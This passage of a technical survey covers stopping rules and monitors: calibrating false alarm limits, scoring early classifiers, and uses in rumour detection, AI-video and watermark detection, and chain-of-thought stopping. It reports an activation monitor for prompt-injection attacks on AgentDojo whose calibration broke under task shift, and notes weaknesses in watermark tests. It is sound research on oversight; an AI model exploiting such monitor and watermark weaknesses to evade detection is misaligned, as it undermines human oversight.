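Sadhuka and colleagues worked with weak verifiers. A common measure of a verifier's quality is the probability that it scores a random successful run above a random failed one, which is 50% for guessing. This probability ranged from 59% to 70% across their six datasets and was 65% on HotpotQA. In the MATH experiment on Mistral, by contrast, the monitors with the Qwen verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions at a 30% target. The harmfulness experiments also fit this explanation. On FineHarm, the verifier's training had prepared it to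 judge incomplete text, and the simple thresholds had the highest power. On the provoked conversations, a general safety classifier supplied the scores, and the calibrated E-valuator had the highest power.

Rounding may also have affected the HotpotQA result. A language model that writes down a probability tends to choose round numbers, so many successful runs probably share the same lowest score. A threshold at that value flags either all of those runs or none, which could explain why the calibrated raw score had a false alarm rate of only 12% when the target allowed 40%. Combining several rounded scores into a ratio breaks most of the ties. Rounding cannot explain the result on MATH, however, because the verifier's score there was a computed probability.

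A good verifier probably matters more than the choice between the two monitors. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the Qwen verifier with Mistral's probabilities for its own tokens, power at the 30% target fell from over 90% to about 50%.

### When the data change

Calibration protects the error guarantee when the learned ratio is poor, but the guarantee then depends on the calibration data. Conformal risk control requires only that streams be exchangeable, while the high-probability rule in E-valuator requires independent draws from one population. Ville's inequality needs no calibration data, but harmless streams must still fit the null hypothesis, and a learned ratio must remain accurate on new streams.

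None of these limits on false alarms depends on the bad streams. If scammers change their script, a scam detector still flags at most 5% of honest calls, though it may no longer catch any scams. The operator could mistake the drop in alarms for a drop in fraud. By contrast, the limit on missed detections from Schirmer and colleagues holds only while the bad streams resemble those in the calibration set.

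Changes in the harmless class break the limit on false alarms. Suppose an election makes harmless threads more heated, so that the detector flags 40% of their items instead of 30%. By item 28, the fixed test's false alarm rate rises from 4.9% to 30.5%. The rate for the e-process with a threshold of 20 rises from 3.3% to 18.8%, and it would be higher still with the threshold of 13.5 calibrated on the old threads. An e-process whose null includes flag rates up to 40% keeps its 5% limit but takes much longer to detect bad streams.

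*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports such a failure within a single benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions planted in the results of its tools. Gao's monitor was a small classifier that read the agent's internal activations before its next action. Gao set the threshold on 100 harmless cases, with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be at most 8.9%. On test cases with different user tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and a version that also used the visible text flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

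The sample is small, and the experiment covers one agent and one type of attack. But the tasks all came from the same benchmark, and the change from a benchmark to real use is usually larger. The video detector that exceeded its 5% target on a different dataset failed in the same way, but less severely.

Gao also shows that the guarantee depends on what counts as one stream. In the AgentDojo experiment, a false alarm on any of ten attempts at the same task made the whole case count as a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per attempt and the attempts are independent, about 40% of harmless cases produce at least one alarm. An operator who calibrates on single attempts and then lets the agent retry will see false alarms in far more cases than planned.

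In deployed language models, a change can come from the prompts, the model itself, the search system, the tools, users' feedback or the policy on refusals, according to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026). The paper proposes reducing the system's behaviour to a sequence of numbers and testing that sequence for a change. Such a test cannot certify that the old threshold still works, and it can miss subtle changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to reassess, for example by collecting a new representative sample.

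Checking the false alarm rate directly requires labels. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 20 needs about 145 labelled harmless streams on average to detect the change. A platform that labels 20 a day would take about a week to detect it, and would then need new calibration data.

### An experiment that could settle it

Resolving the dispute over the ratio requires one experiment that runs all the monitors on the same streams with several verifiers. The verifiers should range from weak to strong and include one that writes rounded probabilities. The experiment should hold the achieved false alarm rate equal across monitors, then report the share of all bad streams that each monitor has caught by each step. If verifier quality explains the disagreement, E-valuator's advantage should shrink as the verifier improves and disappear once the verifier's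 latest score already reflects the whole prefix.

A researcher can first run a simpler check by training one classifier on all the scores so far and another on only the latest score and the step number. If they predict success equally well, the earlier scores add nothing, and a threshold on the latest score, adjusted for the step, should be enough.

The experiment should also vary the share of successful runs and the length of the streams, since an estimated ratio with Ville's threshold should fail most often when successes are rare or when many items each carry little evidence. To measure the effect of changing data, the researchers would calibrate on one period or set of tasks and test on a later period or different tasks. This needs many more harmless streams than Gao had. A measured false alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points with 75 streams and 0.7 with 1,000.

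## How stopping rules are scored

A stopping rule is scored on how often its decisions are right and how much of each stream it reads. If one rule is better than another on both, it scores higher on any sensible measure. More often, one rule is more accurate and the other is quicker, and which one scores higher depends on the measure.

### Accuracy and earliness in one number

*Earliness* is the average share of a stream that a rule reads before deciding, so a lower value means a quicker rule. Deciding after 14 of 28 posts gives an earliness of 0.5. Researchers often report accuracy, earliness and a harmonic mean that combines them:

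$$\frac{2\times\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{earliness})}{\text{accuracy}+(1-\text{earliness})}$$

The evaluation of *FETERS* (2026), a method that learns early classification from a few labelled examples, uses these three measures on 93 datasets. The main alternative to the harmonic mean is a weighted sum, for which lower values are better:

$$w\times(1-\text{accuracy})+(1-w)\times\text{earliness}$$

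The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters. The sum equals the average penalty if each mistake adds w and reading a whole stream adds 1 − w.

The table compares three rules on streams from two equally common classes. Rule C tosses a coin after 5% of the stream.

| Rule | Accuracy | Earliness | Harmonic mean (higher is better) | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Weighted sum, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
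| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

B and a coin toss both beat A on the harmonic mean. A is clearly the best rule on the weighted sum with a weight of 0.9, which counts one mistake as much as reading nine whole streams. A and B tie at a weight of two thirds, where a mistake counts as much as reading two whole streams.

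With the weighted sum, the user must state this exchange rate. The harmonic mean also has one, but the user cannot set it, and it differs from rule to rule. For small changes, one point of accuracy is worth ((1 − earliness)/accuracy)² points of earliness, or about 0.3 points for rule A and 0.8 for rule B. A slow rule like A can therefore give up three points of accuracy to read one point less of the stream and keep the same harmonic mean. A rule that reads every stream to the end has a harmonic mean of zero, even if it never makes a mistake.

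In the running example, with harmless and bad streams equally common, the harmonic mean is above 0.6 for the SPRT with a forced decision at item 28 and about 0.35 for the fixed test with curtailment. But the fixed test is the better choice if a mistake is worse than reading 700 extra items (25 whole threads), a threshold that corresponds to a weight of about 0.96.

### What an average earliness hides

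Earliness depends on whether one averages over threads or pools all the posts. A rule that reads five posts of a 10-post thread and five of a 100-post thread has an average earliness of 0.275 (the mean of 0.5 and 0.05), which describes a typical thread. The same rule reads only 9% of all the posts, a measure of its workload.

The average can also mix classes that a rule treats very differently. In the running example, the e-process with a threshold of 20 reads about 54% of a bad stream on average but 98% of a harmless one, because it never clears a stream early. If one stream in a thousand is bad, the rule's earliness is 0.98, which doesn't show how quickly it catches bad streams. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a paper about lakes on the surface of glaciers, reports that most early classifiers apply a single trade-off to every stream in a dataset,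 whatever its class, and instead measures how earliness differs between outcomes.

What counts as a good earliness score depends on where the evidence lies in the stream, which varies between datasets. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, three language models read 100 failed dialogues or agent runs from each of five datasets and rated how much each turn contributed to the failure. The first turn with a high rating came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. Few rules could be both accurate and very early on such data. However, the models were given the outcome before rating the turns, and earlier turns may help predict a failure without contributing to it.

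Measuring earliness in turns also ignores computing time. In the same experiments, a monitor that asked the language model GPT-5.2 for a verdict took about three to four seconds per decision, while a small trained monitor took 34 to 112 milliseconds. In a fast conversation, two monitors that raise the alarm at the same turn may therefore alert the operator at different times.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

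A researcher who does not want to choose a weight can run a rule at many settings and plot accuracy against earliness. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form the *Pareto front*. *When Evidence is Sparse* summarizes each plot with two numbers. The *hypervolume* is the area of the plot containing every combination of accuracy and earliness that at least one of the rule's settings matches or beats. *IGD+* is the average shortfall from the best front that all the compared methods achieve together. A method with more settings covers more area, so the paper limits each method to 11 settings.

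The experiments compared four triggers using the same failure predictor: a plain threshold on its output, the published learned triggers Alert and FIRMBOUND, and the paper's own trigger, α-STOP, which lets the user change the trade-off without retraining. On all five datasets, α-STOP had the highest hypervolume and the plain threshold had the second highest. For appointment-booking dialogues, the values were 0.584 for α-STOP, 0.511 for the threshold, 0.410 for FIRMBOUND and 0.361 for Alert. Part of α-STOP's lead comes from an extra input, a summary of the conversation so far.

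The ranking still varies with the measure. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the language-model monitor reached the highest accuracy at any setting (96.6%, compared with 94.3% for α-STOP), but its hypervolume was lower (0.846, compared with 0.896) because it needed more turns. On the appointment dialogues, α-STOP had a slightly higher best accuracy than the plain threshold (80.8% and 79.7%), but the threshold had the higher best F1 score (0.726 and 0.706), a measure that ignores correctly cleared streams. Both differences on the dialogues are within the margin of error.

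Hypervolume counts the whole range of trade-offs, including ones that no user would choose. A hospital that needs at least 95% accuracy gains nothing from a rule's excellent performance at 70%. With IGD+, adding another method to the comparison can move the best front, which changes the scores of all the others.

Another approach measures how far a rule's decisions are from the optimal decision times. In the Alert experiments by Renault and colleagues, when the delay cost was low, Alert⁺ decided further from those times than CALIMERA but had a lower average cost. Distance from the optimal time is therefore a poor substitute for average cost, since deciding ten items late may add almost nothing to the cost.

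When costs change after deployment, a single average can hide a slow recovery. Renault and colleagues therefore also report cumulative regret, the total cost of a rule minus that of a reference rule. They score each new stream before updating the trigger on it, so a rule is never scored on costs it has already learned from.

### Accuracy after each piece of the stream

A prefix curve shows how well a classifier does after the first item, the second and so on. For a detector, performance at each point is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random bad stream scores higher than a random harmless one. The curve describes the classifier at fixed times, when every stream has the same length. It can't be used to compare two stopping rules on the same classifier, because both have the same curve.

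Differences in stream length can distort the curve. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the AUC of a detector of AI-generated video after each chunk of 16 frames. The AUC fell from 0.80 after the first chunk to 0.64 for whole clips, but the generated clips were shorter than the real ones. The detector uses the highest score so far, so the longer real clips had more chances to produce a high score. On clips of matched length, the AUC was 0.68 after every chunk, so waiting neither helped nor hurt.

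As a useful control, they also compared real clips with other real clips. The AUC should have been 0.5 but was 0.63, because the detector could partly tell the sources apart. The AUC of 0.64 for whole clips is barely higher, so it is very weak evidence that the detector recognises generated video.

The AUC also weighs all false alarm rates equally, although few users would accept a rate of 50%. Suppose detector D scores half of all bad streams above every harmless one and cannot distinguish the other half from harmless streams. Its AUC is 0.75, and at a 5% false alarm rate it catches 52.5% of bad streams. Detector E has normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes. Its AUC is 0.80, but it catches only 32% of bad streams at the same false alarm rate. A platform that can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate should choose D, despite its lower AUC.

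### Matching false alarm rates

Comparing power at the same false alarm rate avoids this problem if the monitors' actual rates match. Two monitors with the same target rate can have very different actual rates. In the HotpotQA comparison by Sadhuka and colleagues, the calibrated raw score caught far fewer failures than E-valuator, partly because its false alarm rate was much further below the permitted limit.

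A fair comparison sets each threshold so that both monitors have the same false alarm rate on the test streams. This shows which score is better but not which calibration procedure is, because thresholds can't be chosen from test labels in deployment. Power that a calibration procedure gains by exceeding its target false alarm rate should not count in its favor.

### Delay among the streams that a monitor catches

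Schirmer and colleagues average the detection delay over only the bad streams that a monitor flags. A missed stream has no alarm time, but leaving it out can make a worse monitor look quicker.

Suppose there are 100 bad streams. Monitor F catches 60 easy ones, each after 40% of the stream, and misses the rest. Monitor G catches the same 60 at the same point and another 30 hard ones after 90%. F's mean delay is 0.40, and G's is

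$$\frac{60\times0.40+30\times0.90}{90}\approx0.57$$

G looks slower, although it is never later than F on any stream and catches half as many again.

Counting each missed stream as an alarm at the end gives a mean alarm time of 0.64 for F and 0.61 for G, which puts G ahead. However, this scores a miss the same as an alarm on the last item. Reporting the share of all bad streams caught by several points in the stream is more informative. Both monitors have caught 60% by the 40% mark, but by the 90% mark G has caught 90% and F has still caught only 60%.

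This effect probably explains little of the longer delay that Schirmer and colleagues found for the calibrated E-valuator on maths problems, because the E-valuator had about the same power as the high-probability threshold on the raw score.

*When Evidence is Sparse* averages the alarm time over every run with an alert, including false alarms. A monitor can therefore improve its score by staying silent on difficult runs or by raising false alarms early. To check for silence on difficult runs, the paper also plots earliness against recall, the share of failures that a monitor catches. α-STOP kept its advantage in that comparison, so raising fewer alerts does not explain the advantage.

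### A shared benchmark

Different papers use different classifiers, datasets and measures, so their published scores are hard to compare. To address this, Renault and colleagues recoded the methods for a 2025 survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They gave each trigger function the predictions of the same classifier, MiniROCKET, a fast general-purpose classifier for time series. They tested nine triggers, including the plain confidence threshold. That threshold was also one of three simple baselines, and the other two were deciding at the first opportunity and waiting for the whole stream.

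Renault and colleagues used 77 datasets from the UCR archive, the standard collection in the field, and 34 datasets without normalisation. Of the 34, 14 came from the same archive. The other 20 were originally for predicting a number, which they turned into two classes by splitting at a threshold. They measured average cost with the weight on mistakes going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the two kinds of costs they later used for Alert. Under standard costs, all errors count equally and the cost of delay grows linearly, while under anomaly-detection costs, misses are penalised heavily and the cost of delay grows exponentially.

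| Costs | Datasets | Leading triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 from the archive | ECONOMY, CALIMERA, Mori and colleagues' rule and the plain threshold, ahead at almost every weight |
| Standard | 34 without normalisation | Similar order, but six triggers share the lead at weights of 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Anomaly detection | 34 without normalisation | ECONOMY best overall, with Mori and colleagues' rule close behind |
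| Anomaly detection | 77 from the archive | CALIMERA best at every weight |

Under standard costs, the plain threshold did as well as much more elaborate methods. Under the anomaly-detection costs, it fell out of the leading group but still did well, even though it ignores the rising delay cost. Renault and colleagues explain that this cost rose steeply only after about 60% of the stream, by which time the classifier was usually confident enough to stop. A delay cost that rises sharply near the start would be a harder test.

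Deciding at once or waiting for the end also did better than most of the published methods at seven of ten weights. Much of this follows from the choice of weights. At a weight of 0.3, with two equally common classes, tossing a coin before the first item incurs a penalty of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the same as reading 21% of the stream. No rule that reads more than that on average can beat the coin. At the largest weight below 1, a mistake counts as much as reading nine whole streams, far fewer than the 25 at which the fixed test and the SPRT break even in the running example. An evenly spaced grid of weights therefore leaves out many of the applications in which accuracy matters most.

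The original version of TEASER tunes its settings for the harmonic mean, so it made the same decisions at every weight, and its accuracy and earliness formed a single point on the plot. Two older methods that ignore costs also stayed at one point. Both read about half of each stream, with average accuracies of about 64% and 77%, and the leading methods clearly outperformed them.

The ranking held when Renault and colleagues replaced MiniROCKET with two other classifiers, but it was more sensitive to the quality of the probabilities. When they left out the adjustment that makes the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, the cost of both CALIMERA and the plain threshold rose significantly at a weight of 0.8. Comparing a stopping rule that received adjusted probabilities with one that received raw scores would therefore not separate the quality of the rules from the quality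 of the scores.

#### The effect of normalisation

About 71% of the archive's datasets contain normalised series. Wu and colleagues objected that normalisation can leak information about values that have not yet arrived. To measure the effect, Renault and colleagues normalised a copy of each dataset in their new collection and ran the standard-cost comparison on both versions. If leakage helped, costs should have been lower on the normalised copies.

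Eight of the nine triggers had a higher average cost on the normalised copies, and the order of the methods barely changed. The differences in cost were significant only for Mori and colleagues' rule and a version of TEASER tuned for average cost, and only at a weight of 0.8. CALIMERA had a lower cost on the original data for 25 datasets and a higher cost for nine, but its average cost was only 0.013 lower, and the difference was not significant.

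Normalisation therefore probably did not determine which triggers led the benchmark, though it may have inflated some published accuracies. Normalising a series leaks information about its future values but also discards its scale, information that can help classification, and the experiment measures only the net effect. Renault and colleagues call their result inconclusive and say that leakage may matter on other datasets.

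#### Limits of the benchmark

Renault and colleagues selected datasets on which classification improves as more of the series arrives, because good triggers cannot be told from bad ones without such improvement. Some of their 34 datasets barely meet this condition on the test data. For pedestrian counts in a city's Chinatown, the AUC is no higher in the middle or at the end of the series than near the start. For a Bitcoin dataset, it is 5% to 6% lower. An early guess is hard to beat on such data, so the triggers look more alike.

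The benchmark also relies heavily on average ranks, which ignore the size of the differences in cost. Suppose one trigger has costs of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 on three datasets and another has costs of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. The first trigger has the better average rank because it wins on two datasets, but its mean cost is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the second. Renault and colleagues also report mean costs, so readers can check for this.

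The benchmark covers only methods that separate the classifier from the trigger, so it cannot show whether a single network that learns both tasks would do better.

### The minimum that a report should contain

These findings suggest that a report on a stopping rule should include at least the following:

- The cost of each kind of mistake and of delay, or the limit on false alarms, that the application requires, with results for a range of values around it. A harmonic mean is no substitute.
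- Results for deciding at once, for waiting until the end and for a tuned confidence threshold, all using the same classifier and the same adjusted probabilities as the new rule.
- The achieved false alarm rate and power, or the accuracy for each class when there is no harmless class, with confidence intervals and the number of test streams. For one set of dialogues in *When Evidence is Sparse*, the 90% interval for α-STOP's best accuracy ran from 71% to 84%, so small differences there mean little.
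- The share of all streams in each class that the rule has decided by several points, in items or seconds as well as in percent. Computing time belongs in the seconds.
- The lengths of the streams in each class, a comparison on streams of matched length, and any preprocessing that uses values from the future.
- The cost on each dataset, and not only the average rank.

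## Uses in misinformation detection and beyond it

Early stopping suits misinformation detection because each repost of a story adds evidence about it, but also does harm if the story is false.

### Rumours on social networks

Early systems classified every rumour at the same checkpoint, such as after the first five reposts or a set number of hours, however unclear the case was. In *Early Rumour Detection*, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2019) trained a system to choose when to decide for each story. One component classifies the story from the text of all the posts so far. After each batch of posts, a second component either releases that classification or waits. The second component learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct classification, a large penalty for a wrong one and a small penalty for each wait.

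On 4,664 stories from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, the system was 93.3% accurate and decided after 7.5 hours on average, compared with 95.7% accuracy when its classifier read every post. On Twitter, where the average story had only 17 posts, accuracy was 85.8% after about four posts and 87.3% after all of them. Deciding early on Twitter lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but it reduced the share of rumours that the system caught from 82.3% to 73.5%.

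Measured detection times also depend on when a dataset says a rumour began. Zeng and Gao (2022), in *Early Rumor Detection Using Neural Hawkes Process with a New Benchmark Dataset*, searched for earlier posts about stories in the standard datasets. One rumour, that the street artist Banksy had posted a drawing in tribute to Charlie Hebdo, starts at midnight in the Twitter data that Zhou and colleagues used. Zeng and Gao found a post from 20:09 the evening before and a first denial at 23:48. The dataset therefore starts this rumour almost four hours late, which is longer than the 3.4 hours that the system by Zhou and colleagues took on average to decide on Twitter. Zeng and Gao built a new dataset by searching backwards from the first fact-check. Their detector stops when it expects its verdict not to change again, which does not guarantee that the verdict is correct.

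### When only false stories cost more as they spread

*QuickStop* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2019) combines a likelihood ratio with explicit costs. It uses data on who spreads a story, not the story's text. A classifier sorts each repost into one of four types, using the profiles of the user who reposted and the user they reposted from. The types follow one another with different probabilities in true and false stories. For example, after a repost of the type most typical of true news, the type most typical of misinformation comes next with probability 42.1% in a false story and 1.2% in a true one, so this sequence multiplies the likelihood ratio by 35. If another repost of the true-news type comes next instead, it divides the ratio by 5.

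With the published probabilities, the log of the ratio rises by about 0.59 per repost in a false story, three times as fast as in the running example. If the model is right, the ratio reaches 20 after about five reposts.

In the main experiment, a mistake carries a penalty of 10, and each further repost adds 0.05 only if the story is false. The expected penalty for waiting for one more repost is 0.05 times the probability that the story is false, which gives 0.005 for a story that is 10% likely to be false and 0.045 for one that is 90% likely. Wei and colleagues proved that the best rule compares the probability that the story is false with an upper and a lower threshold, which depend on the type of the latest repost but not on how far the story has spread. The thresholds need to be computed only once, so applying the rule as reposts arrive takes very little computation.

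QuickStop classified Weibo stories with 93% accuracy after an average of fewer than 15 reposts, while the stories averaged 2,031 reposts. None of ten other classifiers reached 93% with 500 reposts. The most accurate of them came close to 93% when given whole stories, but it missed 9.7% of the false ones, compared with 3.1% for QuickStop. The test set had only about 195 stories, so QuickStop's accuracy has a standard error of almost two percentage points. The other classifiers used different models and inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

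Platforms often see only part of how a story spreads. Oren-Loberman, Azar and Huleihel (2023), in *Online Auditing of Information Flow*, extended the model to this case by averaging over the possible missing links. With half the reposts in each Weibo story hidden at random, their method was 86% accurate after 6.3 reposts on average, while QuickStop was 85% accurate after 12.75. QuickStop's accuracy was eight points lower than in the 2019 test, which excluded small stories.

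Exact thresholds take too much computation in this extended model, so Oren-Loberman and colleagues stop when a new repost changes the probability that the story is false by less than 0.001. Unless the latest repost carries almost no evidence, this happens only when the model gives one verdict a probability of about 99%. Since 14% of the verdicts were wrong, the model was overconfident.

Toma and Huleihel (2024), in *Sequential Classification of Misinformation*, allowed more than two classes, such as true news, false gossip and false political news. They also replaced the hand-built model of reposts with a graph neural network, which learns directly from the network of users. The table compares its accuracy on Weibo stories with two classes to that of a classifier designed to read the whole story.

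| Reposts read | Sequential network | Whole-story classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| All (988 on average) | 86.2% | 90.0% |

The sequential network is better early on, but the whole-story classifier is better by almost four points at the end. Reading everything with the whole-story classifier avoids 5.9 mistakes per hundred stories compared with using the sequential network after five reposts. Waiting is worthwhile only if a mistake is worse than about 17,000 further reposts. A researcher who labels old stories might accept that trade-off, but a platform that wants to limit the spread of a rumour would not. Toma and Huleihel count a repost as a thousandth of a mistake, so by their weighting the wait would be as bad as about one mistake per story.

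Their results also cast doubt on the need to model how reposts depend on one another. On the two-class Weibo data, a simpler test that treats reposts as independent had an average accuracy of 82.7%, and the version that models the dependence had 83.0%. On four classes of Twitter stories, the simpler test did better, with 85.1% against 83.9%. The comparison with QuickStop is less informative, and swapped labels are a likely reason. QuickStop's accuracy after one repost on the two-class Weibo data was 20.6%, and reversing every answer would give 79.4%, exactly the accuracy of both these tests at that point.

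None of these methods caps the false alarm rate as calibration does. Toma and Huleihel bound the error rate, but only for data that follow their model. All the accuracies above come from replaying finished stories, and about half of the stories in the Weibo data are false. With the error rates from the 2023 study (8% of true stories flagged, 18% of false ones missed), a platform that checks 1,000 stories, ten of them false, would catch about eight false stories and wrongly flag about 79 true ones. Fact-checkers could use such alarms to choose which stories to read first, but the alarms could not justify automatic removal.

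### AI-generated video

Real clips are the null class for a detector of AI-generated video. The detector by Cakiroglu and colleagues receives a clip in chunks of 16 frames. It uses a record of how blocks of the picture move from frame to frame, which video compression already stores in the file. It condenses this motion into 13 numbers per chunk and scores them with about 100,000 multiplications, compared with about 18 billion for a neural network that processes the pixels.

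The detector flags a clip as soon as its highest score so far crosses a threshold calibrated on real clips. If the clip ends without an alarm, the detector clears it when the highest score is well below the threshold and passes it to a heavier model when the score is just below. A real clip therefore always runs to the end. The number of mistakes changes by exactly the difference between the two models' mistakes on the clips that the detector passes on:

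$$\text{errors with both}=\text{errors of first}-\big(\text{errors of first}-\text{errors of second}\big)_{\text{passed on}}$$

When the detector passed 15% of clips to a heavier model, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.78. The heavier model corrected 130 verdicts and made 60 correct ones wrong. Running it on every chunk of every clip would have taken seven times as much computation and given an accuracy of only 0.76. Passing on more clips eventually lowered accuracy, which fell to 0.69 when 89% of clips went to the heavier model, because it misjudged many clips that the first stage had judged correctly.

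A vision-language model, which takes about 16 seconds per clip, was a better second stage than the pixel network, classifying 80% of the clips near the threshold correctly compared with 61%. The system had to send 55% of clips to the vision-language model to reach an accuracy of 0.79, while that model alone reached 0.80. Using the motion data first therefore avoided slightly under half of the vision-language model's computation but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

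With a target false alarm rate of 5%, the first stage flagged 3.9% of real clips on data like the calibration set. On a different dataset, it flagged 6.8%, while recalibrating the threshold after every chunk gave a rate of 19.1%. The 5% limit covers only the first stage. If that stage passes 15% of real clips to the heavier model, which wrongly flags a fifth of them, the overall false alarm rate rises by three percentage points. An operator who needs to cap the false alarm rate of the whole system has to calibrate both stages together.

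The detector also performs much worse because it uses the highest score. Its AUC over whole clips is 0.64, compared with 0.885 for the average score over the same chunks. Cakiroglu and colleagues accept this because an average can fall again after crossing a threshold, which would invalidate their proof. However, the detector could keep the highest average so far and calibrate a threshold on that, and the same false alarm limit would follow from the argument in the section on calibration. Averages over one or two chunks are noisy, so the rule might have to wait for a few chunks before its first check. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not test this version, so how much of the gap it would close is unclear.

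### Watermarked text

Some language models can watermark the text they write. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous token determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each step, and the model favours tokens from the half called green. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. The null class is text written without the key, in which each new token is green with probability 1/2.

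Suppose 70% of the tokens in marked text are green. A green token then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and any other token multiplies it by 0.6. In marked text, the log of the ratio rises by 0.082 per token on average. A school system that checks a million essays may want a false alarm rate of one in a million, so the threshold is a million. By Wald's identity, the test reaches it after about 168 tokens on average. A fixed test with the same false alarm rate and 95% power needs about 245 tokens, by the formula that gave 27 items for the running example, so stopping early uses almost a third fewer tokens on average.

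The false alarm guarantee is unusually strong because the probability of 1/2 comes from the design of the watermark and does not have to be estimated. Words in human writing depend heavily on one another, but this does not affect the guarantee because the randomness is in the key. Repeated pairs of tokens are an exception, since the second appearance has the same colour as the first and adds no evidence.

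If a song's refrain has eight pairs of tokens, all eight are green for one refrain in 256, which multiplies the ratio by 14.8. If the detector counts six repeats of that refrain, the ratio exceeds ten million. The false alarm rate for such songs could then be closer to one in 256 than to one in a million. Counting each distinct pair only once solves this.

The test has less power on text such as computer code or famous quotations, where the next token is often almost certain and the model can rarely produce a green one instead. If only 55% of tokens are green, a bettor who assumes 70% loses money on average and usually never reaches the threshold. Even a bettor who assumes the correct 55% needs about 2,800 tokens to reach it.

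Stopping early has little benefit when a detector checks a finished essay, because every token is already available, checking them all takes almost no compute, and the most powerful test uses all of them. An e-process is more useful when more evidence can arrive. For example, a moderator who suspects that an account is automated can check its posts one at a time until the evidence is strong enough.

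### Ending a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, often settle on an answer early and keep writing. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use an e-process to decide when to end the reasoning. After each paragraph, they make the model state its answer so far. Their best signal counts how many paragraphs in a row have produced the same answer, up to eight, and divides the count by eight. They smooth this number and bet that it will stay above its own slow-moving average:

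$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(s_i-e_i)\big)$$

Here s is the smoothed signal, e is its slow average, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1/2 that depends only on earlier paragraphs. When the process reaches 1/α, the system accepts the current answer. A second process bets that the signal will fall. If that process reaches its threshold first, the system sends the question to a fallback, such as another model.

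The null is that the signal has no tendency to rise above its slow average. If that is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever accepting an answer early to α. It does not limit the probability of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a model misreads a question and gives the same wrong answer after every paragraph. The signal rises steadily, and the slow average lags behind. If the average starts at the signal's first value, the process passes 10 (the threshold for α = 10%) at paragraph 15 and 100 at paragraph 27, just as it would if the repeated answer were right.

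Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measure its effect with three openly available models on four sets of maths problems. Under the null, the limit on the expected final value of the process is 1, but their estimates of this limit range from 158 to 1,118 across the 12 combinations. The false alarm bound grows by the same factor, so even at α = 1% it exceeds 100% in every combination and gives no guarantee.

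Lee and colleagues also report the accuracy gap that Ringel and colleagues calibrate, here the share of runs that lost a right answer by stopping early. The gap averaged 26% at α = 10% and was still 13% at α = 1%. At α = 10%, it ranged from 16% to 41% across combinations of model and dataset. The same setting therefore works without calibration on any model and dataset, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, but its error rate differs between them.

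#### What the stops saved

With half the tokens, the method was right on 57.4% of problems, compared with 72.6% for full runs. Conformal Thinking, the main rival, calibrates its thresholds on labelled runs. When both systems could also give up on a question, it reached at most 44.1% with half the tokens. When they could only accept answers early, the difference was much smaller, with 56.7% for the method and 54.5% for Conformal Thinking. Conformal Thinking had only 50 labelled runs to calibrate on, too few for strict targets, so more labels might close the remaining gap.

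Asking for an answer after every paragraph adds 45% to 85% to the number of tokens in a full run, depending on the model and the problems. If the added tokens are spread about evenly over the run, the system has to stop after 54% to 69% of the reasoning to use no more tokens than a full run without these checks.

Lee and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that includes the computation used by the checks. The table shows the accuracy at a given share of a full run's computation, along with the accuracy from stopping every run at a fixed point.

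| Computation, share of a full run | E-process | Fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.3% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| 70% | 56.6% | 54.8% |

The accuracy at half the computation is almost ten points below the 57.4% in the first comparison. The first comparison probably measures savings against a full run that also includes the checks, since the method reaches its full accuracy there at 100% of the tokens. In the second comparison, the stopping rule is clearly better than a fixed cut-off when computation is very limited, but its lead shrinks to less than two points at 70%. At around 80%, methods without checks begin to overtake it. Neither approach comes close to the accuracy of a full run, so the method is useful mainly when a full run would take too much computation.

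The method was also more accurate than a fixed cut-off outside mathematics. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it answered 52.8% correctly with 40% of the tokens, compared with 44.7% for the fixed cut-off. With 80% of the tokens, the figures were 59.4% and 56.8%, so the advantage again shrank as the budget grew.

### Lakes on glaciers

In summer, meltwater collects in lakes on the surface of glaciers, and satellites photograph the lakes repeatedly. A lake may drain through a crack in the ice, drain over the surface or last until it freezes. Each lake's series of images is a stream, and the horizon is the end of the melt season. None of the outcomes is a harmless class, so a false alarm rate does not describe the errors well. A guarantee would have to limit the errors for each outcome separately, for example with an accuracy gap calibrated on lakes whose fate is known.

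According to the glacier-lake study in the previous section, a lake's fate can be known long before the season ends. How early probably depends on the outcome, partly because some outcomes are events and others are the absence of an event. A lake can drain through a crack within hours, so two images, one with the lake and one without it, may be enough to show that it drained. A lake that will freeze in autumn looks much like one that has not drained yet, so each further image rules out drainage only a little more. Similarly, a few posts can show moderators that a thread is harmful, but no single post can show that it will stay harmless.

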